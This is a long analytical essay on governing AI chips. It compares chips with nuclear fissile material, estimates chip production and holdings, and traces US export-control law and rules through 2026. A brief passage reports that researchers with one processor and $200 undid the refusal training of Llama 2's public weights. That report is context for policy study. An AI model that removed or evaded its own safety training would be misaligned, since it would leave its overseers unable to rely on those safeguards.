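The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Kahn and Horowitz concede that export controls delay competitors from catching up. Sastry and colleagues say that control of compute may decide when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads. The remaining disagreement is mostly factual, about how long the delay lasts and what a government can do with it.

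Kahn and Horowitz also object that the value of AI depends on quality in a different way from the value of nuclear weapons. Having even one crude bomb changes a state's position, while AI is more like aircraft or engines, where a better one is worth more and an older one is still useful. A government that refuses to supply chips can therefore weaken a rival's AI but can't keep the rival from having AI at all. The supplier may still gain bargaining power, since a buyer who always wants something better always has a reason to bargain. It gains much less if freely available models that trail the leaders by some months are good enough for most business and military work, which Kahn and Horowitz think possible.

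### Ordinary uses

Klyman and Piliero argue that no line separates civil from military AI. They point to American agreements with nearly 50 countries that receive nuclear fuel and promise not to enrich uranium. A buyer of chips could hardly make an equivalent promise.

Opponents of strict chip controls argue that inspecting chips would intrude on privacy more than inspecting uranium does. Uranium has only two large uses, bombs and power, so an inspector can check the fuel and ignore what people do with the electricity. A chip does the general-purpose work itself, so an inspector looking for dangerous uses has to look at what people are computing. These critics know of no technique that would detect only the dangerous work and keep the rest private. They accept some export controls and customer checks, but they fear that a regime strict enough to stop dangerous AI would give its operators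 a tool for permanent authoritarian rule, particularly when democracies are weakening.

Sastry and colleagues reply that controls can leave nearly everyone unaffected. They estimate that data center AI chips were less than 1 percent of high-end chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more combative answer in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He defends Plan A, the course of action recommended in *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would require chip factories, chip buyers and data centers to register and accept inspections. Alexander compares this with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require the same of factories and pharmacies and, he argues, haven't turned the country into a police state. He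 guesses that chip companies would go from having about as much annoying regulation as the average American industry to being in the 95th percentile.

His comparison works fairly well for rules about who holds chips, such as registration and export licenses. The resemblance mostly disappears when a government also wants to know or decide what the chips compute, as it would under Plan A. Companies that train models would have to be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run, and the chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt them. Even the medicine rules put each patient's prescription in a database that doctors across the state can read.

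The boundary between AI chips and other chips could also move. Alexander reports an estimate from Plan A that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret today. If production of these devices were heading for about twice its current level, Plan A would consider capping it or redesigning the chips. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that the nuclear comparison fails here, because enrichment is industrial work with no household version, while AI chips are improved versions of things that billions of people own.

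### The product can be copied

Sastry and colleagues think the release of model weights has no real nuclear parallel. Knowing how a bomb works has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still needs fissile material. Anyone who downloads a model's weights skips the expensive step of training it. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers with one processor and $200 undid this training in a version of Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were public. Klyman and Piliero add that reactors, centrifuges and scientists are fairly easy to notice when they cross a border, while many AI models one generation behind the best are free to download.

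Chip controls therefore have to work mainly before or during training, and they can't recall a model that someone has published or stolen. They still have some effect afterwards, because serving a popular model to the public takes thousands of chips. They can constrain a government that wants to run millions of copies in its economy and army, but they do little to stop a small group that wants one copy for a crime.

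### What a loose analogy is good for

Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Nuclear history offers concepts such as deterrence and examples of approaches that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding that some nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is also a lesson. Her review leans toward people who find the analogy productive, because she included only works that engaged closely with a nuclear case and made recommendations. Several of the harshest critiques appeared in magazines and newspapers.

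Her argument also doesn't support copying a nuclear institution directly, because that requires the close similarity that the critics deny. Other models may fit parts of the problem better. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws a comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls the ingredients of weapons as well as the weapons. It also likens cloud companies to banks, since regulated activity has to pass through both, though a company that owns its own chips doesn't need a cloud company.

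The table sets out the main properties and the arguments that each side draws from them.

| Property | Enriched uranium | AI chips | For the comparison | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical form | Metal, powder or gas | Processors mounted in servers | Sastry and colleagues: both are tangible, so an owner can shut others out | Also Sastry and colleagues: the chip is the machine, and data is the material |
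| Detectability | Radioactive, though easy to shield | Not radioactive, but large clusters use megawatts | Sastry and colleagues: large clusters are hard to hide | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: diversion is harder to detect at borders |
| Divisibility | No chain reaction below a certain mass | Half the chips take about twice as long, up to a point | Belfield: leading models need so many chips that random audits would probably expose diversion | Kahn and Horowitz: AI's value rises gradually, with no threshold |
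| Shelf life | Practically unlimited | Chips run for years but fall behind new ones | Belfield: buyers can't stockpile and must come back | Kahn and Horowitz: slightly less advanced technology is still highly effective |
| Ordinary uses | Reactor fuel, research | Nearly any AI work | Sastry and colleagues: data center AI chips are a tiny share of all chips | Klyman and Piliero: nothing separates peaceful from harmful systems |
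| Substitutes | Plutonium | More of the weaker chips, better algorithms, rented computing | Belfield: rivals need years to build their own supply | Kahn and Horowitz: Chinese companies can catch up |
| Copying the product | Each bomb needs its own material | Weights copy at almost no cost | Sastry and colleagues: serving many users still takes many chips | Klyman and Piliero: a released model is nearly impossible to contain |

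### Whose hand is on the valve

The US executive would usually operate any of these controls. Belfield's agreement would reduce a president's discretion, because an international agency would judge whether a buyer complied. National licensing leaves the decision with the US government.

Sastry and colleagues consider control over computing fairly widely distributed today, even though few companies make the chips. They warn that central authority over large amounts of compute would concentrate control of an increasingly important economic and political resource. Companies might capture the regulator and turn it against competitors, and a government might use it to suppress dissent. An attacker could also take control of a remote off switch. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that an agency that monitored chips could learn a great deal about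 companies and the public, and would attract malicious outsiders even if its own staff behaved perfectly.

One proposal is to require several parties to approve a large training run before the chips will start. Sastry and colleagues compare this with permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons that stop one person from using a weapon alone. They note that such a system could spread power by restraining anyone who wants to act alone, or concentrate it in whoever holds a veto. The nuclear locks do both, because a weapon's crew can't arm it without a code released from above, which restrains everyone at the bottom of the chain of command and strengthens the president at the top.

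"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" proposes five guardrails. Regulators should leave small-scale computing and ordinary chips alone. They should use methods that protect privacy, perhaps ones that reveal only whether a computation complied with the rules. They should apply controls in advance only where the harm would be too large to punish or compensate afterwards. They should review the thresholds and lists that define what is controlled at least once a year. The law should limit what and whom regulators can control and what information they can demand, and should provide for public comment, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors and court review.

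The last of these matters most for executive power, and Sastry and colleagues want it in statute where possible. An agency can remove a guardrail that it wrote for itself. The remote-access rule of November 2026 falls short on public comment, because BIS asked for comments only after issuing the rule.

### From chip control to a seizure of power

The gravest version of this worry is that AI could help someone overthrow a democracy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could let a small group, perhaps even a single person, seize power. Rulers today, even dictators, depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. AI that could do their jobs would weaken that check.

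The summary of *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters. One danger is exclusive access to systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking. In the Forethought scenario, a head of state takes advice from such systems on how to equip the armed forces with AI loyal only to him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the term "self-coup" for a seizure of power by people already in office.

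None of this depends on chips. The conclusion that control of chips could serve a coup requires several more claims, nearly all of them empirical. AI would have to become good enough to replace soldiers and officials in large numbers, which is a forecast. Control of chips would also have to bring control of the best AI, which it won't if rivals can match that AI with hardware they already own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions where the world's compute is and how much of it dangerous AI will need.

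The executive would then need to be able to cut off or reassign chips inside the country without a court, Congress or the companies stopping it. Whether it could do so depends partly on the law and partly on whether people would obey. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept some defense contracts, as one possible route to greater control.

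Chips might not be the easiest tool for controlling AI. According to Alexander, the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable in 2026 over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed its return after the company promised more safeguards. The government had leverage over the developer without touching its hardware. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that plotters would pressure or infiltrate whichever institution controls access to the strongest AI. That could be an agency able to switch off data centers, or a company.

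The nuclear record is a poor guide to the risk that a president would use AI to take power at home. Presidents have commanded a nuclear arsenal for some eight decades without using it that way, but an AI system might be able to help run a ministry or arrest an opponent, which a warhead can't do.

Supporters of chip controls answer that leaving chips alone doesn't keep power dispersed. Alexander expects that, without controls, one company would probably win the AI race and then either merge its interests with its government's or fight the government. Plan A is meant to prevent this by slowing development, involving Congress as well as the president, and sharing compute among 10 to 15 companies in several countries. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* argues that racing to an American lead would concentrate power more than a deal with China would. Alexander admits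 that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as a ban on publishing new model weights, and drop the parts that spread it.

The remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose have the same difficulty. They want governments to oversee AI projects more closely and buy AI from several independent suppliers, and developers to share their best systems with multiple stakeholders. Closer oversight would make it harder for a company's leaders to plot in secret, but it would also show the executive more of what the company can do. Whether closer oversight is worthwhile depends partly on how officials and companies behave and partly on a value judgment, since people who agreed on all the probabilities could still disagree about how much liberty to risk for protection against dangerous AI.

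## Production figures: who makes AI chips and how many exist

A president can use AI chips as leverage only if few companies make them and the people he wants to influence still need more. Industry data help in checking both conditions, but most chip counts are estimates because nobody keeps a public register. The fullest estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI.

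### Who holds each step

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines puts the narrowest step in the chip supply chain under the Dutch government's jurisdiction. ASML reported selling 300 new lithography machines of all kinds in 2025, down from 380 in 2024, while its total sales rose from €28.3 billion to €32.7 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, EUV machines made up about two thirds of its machine revenue, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. South Korea was its largest market, with 45 percent.

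Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of the supply of advanced wafers, packaging and memory goes to four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon). TSMC makes and packages the processors for all four. They now take roughly 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging, and in the second half of 2025 they took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory. But they used only about 11 percent of the most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones, personal computers and network equipment need those too. A government that limited advanced wafers would therefore hit phone makers, while advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory go almost entirely to AI.

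SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron supply nearly all of the memory used in AI chips. All three have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from half at the start of 2024.

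Design is the one step where the leading company is American. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest.

| Step | Leading company | Share | Government with jurisdiction | How an American order gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | All | Netherlands | Through the Dutch government, or rules on American technology |
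| Processor manufacture | TSMC | Makes the processors of all four big American designers | Taiwan | Rules on goods made with American technology |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Packages the chips of all four | Taiwan | The same rules |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all of the supply between them | South Korea for two, the United States for Micron | The same rules, and directly for Micron |
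| Chip design | Nvidia | Over 60 percent of AI computing capacity | United States | Directly |

### How American rules reach foreign factories

The Atomic Energy Commission could only ask European governments to keep their centrifuge research secret. The US government has more power over chips. It can ask an allied government to issue an order, but it also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, which nearly every advanced chip factory uses.

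Memory is the clearest case of the American executive cutting off China's supply of a chip component without a foreign government's signature. Samsung, a South Korean company, shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New American rules then all but closed the Chinese market to it, but Chinese firms had already stockpiled memory. Epoch AI estimates that they bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips, and expects the stock to run out in 2026. The rules therefore took well over a year to have their full effect.

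American rules on a foreign manufacturer also depend on how well that manufacturer knows its customers. In 2024 Huawei got around the controls by buying roughly $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo.

Some equipment falls outside the rules. To stack chips vertically, chipmakers have to etch tiny holes through the silicon to connect the layers. By Epoch's reading, American controls cover the etching tools of Lam Research, an American company, but not those of its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. They also don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, earned about 27 percent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter.

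China bought 33 percent of the lithography machines ASML sold in 2025 by unit count, down from 41 percent in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. These were older machines, not EUV. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can still make fairly advanced processors on the older type by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and wastes more chips.

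The United States would also suffer if these steps closed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The United States is still exposed, however, to events in Taiwan that no American official controls.

### How many AI chips there are

Raw chip counts are misleading because a 2026 chip does several times the work of a 2022 one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts them into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The result is mostly the same as a ratio of total processing performance (TPP).

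Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and will sell 5.9 million in 2026. The 2026 chips are equivalent to about 23 million H100s, or nearly four H100s per chip. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and double the previous quarter's total, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents matters most for China. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers under the American limits, and each one counts as only 0.15 of an H100. In the first nine months of 2024, H20s made up about a quarter of the Nvidia units in Epoch's data but provided less than 5 percent of the computing power.

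*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives Epoch AI's first count of the installed base, more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Epoch's later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, with about 16 million in operation. If both that sales estimate and the forecast for 2026 are right, Nvidia will sell more computing power in 2026 than all makers had sold before then.

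New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. At a steady 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in the latest twelve months would make up about 60 percent of all the capacity ever sold. A buyer who lost access to new chips would therefore fall behind quickly, though more slowly than at the 2023 rate.

These figures could be wrong by a lot. Nvidia and its competitors don't consistently publish unit sales, so Epoch estimates them from reported revenue, assumed prices, company remarks and press reports. Most of its 90 percent confidence intervals run from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia numbers and least confident in its Amazon numbers. It counts chips when the maker delivers them, which may be before anyone switches them on, and it doesn't subtract chips that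 owners have retired. It covers only five designers. Like TPP, the H100 equivalent measures theoretical performance, and real speed also depends on software.

### Who has them

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. By location, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent or so.

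The chips in that remainder are widely scattered. State of AI's *Compute Index*, a list of known clusters, gives 1,456 H100s for the French supercomputer Jean Zay, 1,328 for an upgrade to the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, and 320 for Singapore's national center. Yotta, an Indian cloud company, has 8,192. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of Europe's place in AI, counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, though it expects very large projects there to be riskier than in the United States or Europe. At the end of 2025 a regulator could have reached most of the world's AI chips through five companies, but that will be less true by 2030 if these projects go ahead.

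Epoch's totals also leave out graphics cards. Nvidia uses its Blackwell design, the basis of its recent data center chips, in gaming cards and in workstation cards such as the RTX Pro 6000. On paper, the RTX Pro 6000 does 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H100. At that rate, 1,500 of them would equal the 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule on remote access. The card uses ordinary graphics memory, so a shortage of high-bandwidth memory doesn't limit its production. But it lacks the fast direct links that let data center chips work as one machine, so a warehouse full of these cards would be much worse at training a leading model than their combined TPP suggests. They would be better suited to running a finished model that fits on one or a few cards.

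### Comparing chips with fissile material

The November 2026 rule can be roughly compared with nuclear safeguards, because its threshold of about 750 H100s and the IAEA's significant quantity are both amounts at which an authority decided to pay attention. The table compares one year of Nvidia's output with the world's stock of fissile material. The stock figures are round numbers close to the estimates of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts.

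| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium | 750 H100 equivalents |
| Amount | 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium | 23 million H100 equivalents, Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's 2026 output |
| Other assumptions | The uranium averages 90 percent U-235, and all of the material could go into weapons | Paper speeds only, no other makers, and every chip can join a lot |
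| Calculation | 1,250,000 × 0.9 ÷ 25 = 45,000, plus 550,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 69,000 | 23,000,000 ÷ 750 ≈ 31,000 |
| Result | About 114,000 significant quantities | About 31,000 lots in one year |

If Nvidia's output is off by Epoch's usual margin of error, the number of lots could be between 20,000 and 46,000. If the uranium averaged 70 percent U-235 rather than 90, the fissile total would fall to about 104,000. Neither change affects the comparison much. Governments took eight decades to build up their stock, and Nvidia makes more than a quarter as many lots in one year. Epoch expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million H100 equivalents in 2028, which would be about 130,000 lots.

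It is fairer to compare the existing stocks of chips and fissile material. The 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 make about 27,000 lots, fewer than a quarter of the number of significant quantities of fissile material. The five big American companies hold about 19,000 of these lots, leaving just under 8,000 for everyone else. Nuclear-armed states hold nearly all the fissile material, and much of it is outside IAEA inspection. A chip inspector would have fewer lots to find but would deal with many more kinds of owner. With average 2026 Nvidia chips, a lot is only about 190 chips, or 24 eight-chip servers.

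The result depends heavily on the unit, though. A significant quantity is roughly enough for a bomb, while 750 H100s would take years to train a leading model. A cluster of 20,000 could do it in months, and Nvidia's 2026 output would make only about 1,150 clusters of that size. By this count, clusters that can train a leading model in months are about a hundred times scarcer than bomb quantities of fissile material. This suggests that a government could track large clusters far more easily than 750-chip lots, though it doesn't show whether chips or fissile material are more dangerous.

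### China's own output

Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and its output is the best guide to how long American control of supply could last. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia sells. Those chips amount to about 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. At the extremes of Epoch's ranges, that figure reaches 6 percent. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also make AI chips, but Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of domestic computing power, which would put the national total near 1.1 million H100 equivalents.

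Huawei's main difficulty in 2026 is memory. Epoch arrives at 1.5 million by adding up the memory that Huawei can get:

- 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR, which appears to use slower memory from Chinese suppliers
- 430,000 of the older 910C, with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory
- 240,000 of the 950DT, with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 more of the 950DT, with smuggled memory

Only 240,000 of the chips would therefore contain high-bandwidth memory made in China. The 950PR is much less powerful than a leading data center chip. On paper, it has about the same speed and memory bandwidth as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 workstation card.

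The processors are the second difficulty. Without EUV machines, SMIC can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Epoch expects this roughly twofold gap to last until 2030.

Epoch estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026. Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, its advantage in memory would shrink to 11 times as Chinese memory makers catch up, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte would grow to 9 times because its chips improve faster than Huawei's. The overall gap would still be about 100 times. American controls on memory would then matter less than controls on the machines that make processors, over which the Dutch government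 has a say.

Other forecasts differ widely in how many chips Huawei will make but much less in how its output compares with Nvidia's. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that Huawei may struggle to make even 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. It called these assumptions very aggressive because 800,000 was double the highest public estimate at the time, though that figure is now Epoch's central estimate for 2025. Even on these assumptions, it put Huawei's computing power at only 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

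Most of these forecasters have a stake in the numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations was arguing for keeping the export controls, and a large Chinese shortfall supports that case. Epoch sells custom research and advertises that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust it, though it is less clear whether that would raise or lower its estimates of Huawei. Huawei has reasons to sound confident. It expects AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

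Those revenues seem too low for Epoch's unit counts. Epoch's database lists Huawei's older chips at $15,000 to $20,000 each, and at those prices $7.5 billion would pay for at most 500,000 chips, not 800,000. Huawei may charge much less, keep many chips for its own cloud, or make fewer than Epoch thinks. Epoch warns that its ranges for Huawei's past output aren't backed by a revenue model and that readers shouldn't take them too literally. It calls its estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative.

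Outsiders also have limited information about Chinese data centers. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available figures on Chinese clusters as lower bounds. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

In Epoch's optimistic case for China, Chinese factories produce 18 times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so the United States would still be far ahead. It is also about as much computing power as Epoch counted worldwide in its first tally of chip sales.

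## The export-control record: what US law lets a president do with chips

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, measured by computing power, but a president can use that lead only as far as the law lets him restrict chip exports. His main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The previous export law lapsed in 2001, and for 17 years presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. ECRA gave the controls a permanent statutory basis.

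### The powers in the 2018 Act

Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the president controls exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, and the Secretary of Commerce administers the controls on his behalf. The Secretary must consult the departments of State, Defense and Energy, and other agencies where appropriate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which it writes and amends.

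Most goods can be exported without a license. A seller needs one only if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts the item for that destination, buyer or use. AI chips appear on the control list as item 3A090 and the servers that contain them as 4A090. When a company applies to sell them, officials from State, Defense and Energy can object, and a dispute can be appealed through several committees to the president. BIS also announces how it will treat each kind of application. Under a "presumption of denial" it nearly always refuses, while under "case-by-case" review it may approve the sale. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the control list.

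The controls still apply after a chip leaves the United States. A company may need an American license to reexport it (ship it from one foreign country to another) or to transfer it to a new user or a new use within the same foreign country.

BIS controls some chips that never enter the United States through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies when a company makes a product with certain American technology or software, or with equipment derived from them, and the product's destination or buyer is one the rule covers. If a chip from TSMC's factories in Taiwan meets both conditions, TSMC needs a license from Washington to deliver it. TSMC has good reason to comply, because its factories use American machines that need American parts and servicing. In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to more foreign-made goods, including high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *U.S.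 Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's client note.

BIS can also restrict individual companies by adding them to the Entity List. Suppliers then need a license to sell to them, which BIS usually refuses. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. In October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries that make chips for them now need a license before delivering, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

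The quickest tool is the "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a license for particular goods. Officials can give the notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. In August 2022 BIS sent letters that stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best chips to China without a license, weeks before it published any rule. In April 2025 it sent Nvidia another letter, covering the H20, although that chip complied with the published rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter.

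The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most federal agencies to propose a rule, collect comments and answer them before the rule takes effect, and it lets courts strike down rules that are arbitrary. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from both the procedure and the ordinary court review. The Bureau of Industry and Security still invites comments, but it has issued nearly all its major chip restrictions as "interim final rules", which take effect before it has considered the comments.

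### Licenses instead of ownership

Nvidia and its customers own the chips, whereas the government owned the fissile material under the 1946 Act. An American company needs no export license to buy 100,000 H100s and run them in Virginia. ECRA does not let the president order Nvidia to make more chips, deliver them to a buyer he favors or take them back. Emergency and production powers under other laws might let him do some of this.

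The president has much more freedom over exports than he had over fissile material. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required yearly presidential decisions and reports to Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) sets out general purposes and lets the executive decide which items to control, at what thresholds, and for which countries.

When the United States agreed in 2009 to supply the United Arab Emirates with civil nuclear technology, the president had to submit the agreement to Congress for review, and the UAE promised not to enrich uranium. Congress did not have to review the July 2026 BIS rule that let the UAE government and approved companies receive advanced AI chips without a license. The rule also moved the country out of two groups that BIS watches for weapons proliferation and into its group of close partners (BIS, 2026). BIS cited the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion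 and its military partnership with the United States. It approved several American AI companies by name, and others can apply for the same treatment (Skadden, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, 2026).

### Opposite policies under one Act

Between 2022 and 2026 two administrations tightened and loosened the chip controls several times, using the powers that Congress had granted in 2018.

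| Date | Executive action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Letters to Nvidia and AMD | Licenses for their best chips to China |
| October 2022 | First general chip rule | Controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Revised rule | More chips and countries, and Chinese-owned companies anywhere |
| December 2024 | Memory and equipment rule | High-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made goods |
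| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing of AI chips |
| April 2025 | Letter to Nvidia | Licenses for the H20 |
| May 2025 | Announcement | No enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | Deal with Nvidia and AMD | H20 licenses in return for a share of revenue |
| September to November 2025 | Affiliates rule | Entity List extended to majority-owned companies, then suspended for a year |
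| January 2026 | H200 rule | Case-by-case licenses for stronger chips to China |
| May 2026 | Guidance | Confirmation that the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies still applied |
| July 2026 | UAE rule | License-free chips for approved buyers |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licenses for large-scale renting to Chinese companies |

The October 2022 rule covered shipments to China, but Chinese companies could still receive chips elsewhere. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule a year later. From November 17, 2023, sellers also needed a license to supply a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company was in Singapore or Frankfurt. BIS had planned to give the industry 30 days before the new limits on chips took effect, but six days after releasing them, it told Nvidia that the limits on its main products applied immediately.

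The Biden administration imposed its most far-reaching chip controls in its last week, when it published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025. The rule sorted countries into tiers. Close allies kept fairly free access, most other countries faced caps, and arms-embargoed countries faced near-certain refusal. The rule, issued as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also controlled the weights of certain advanced models for the first time. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

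Industry and allied governments protested, and two days before the compliance deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the worldwide licensing rule. BIS left the text in the regulations for another 18 months, so a president could suspend the rule with a press release, without first repealing it.

When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, companies spent a year unsure whether a 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned companies still applied. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, which raised the question of whether it had lapsed too. On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered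 Entities* (2026) describes this as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created. A company that had acted as if the requirement had lapsed could have broken the law.

Presidents can also give up export controls in trade negotiations. On September 30, 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, a step officials justified on national security grounds. Six weeks later it suspended the extension until November 9, 2026 (BIS 2025), as part of a trade truce with China that came out of negotiations over tariffs and rare earths.

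### Charging for a license

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, including the H20, in return for export licenses. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

Two laws count against a deal that trades export licenses for a share of chip revenue from China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a license application. Defenders could say the companies paid voluntarily, since nobody forced them to sell in China, but that argument is weak if the government gave licenses only to companies that agreed to pay. A court can't rule until somebody sues, and the companies had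 little reason to, since Nvidia, for example, was better off with 85 percent of the revenue than with none.

The administration gave exports of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, a sounder legal basis. On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. A seller may ship to China at most half the volume of a product that it sells to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

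The testing requirement also brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States, which allows the government to collect an import duty. The day before BIS published its rule, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow category of advanced chips that included the H200, but exempted chips for data centers in the United States. He used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

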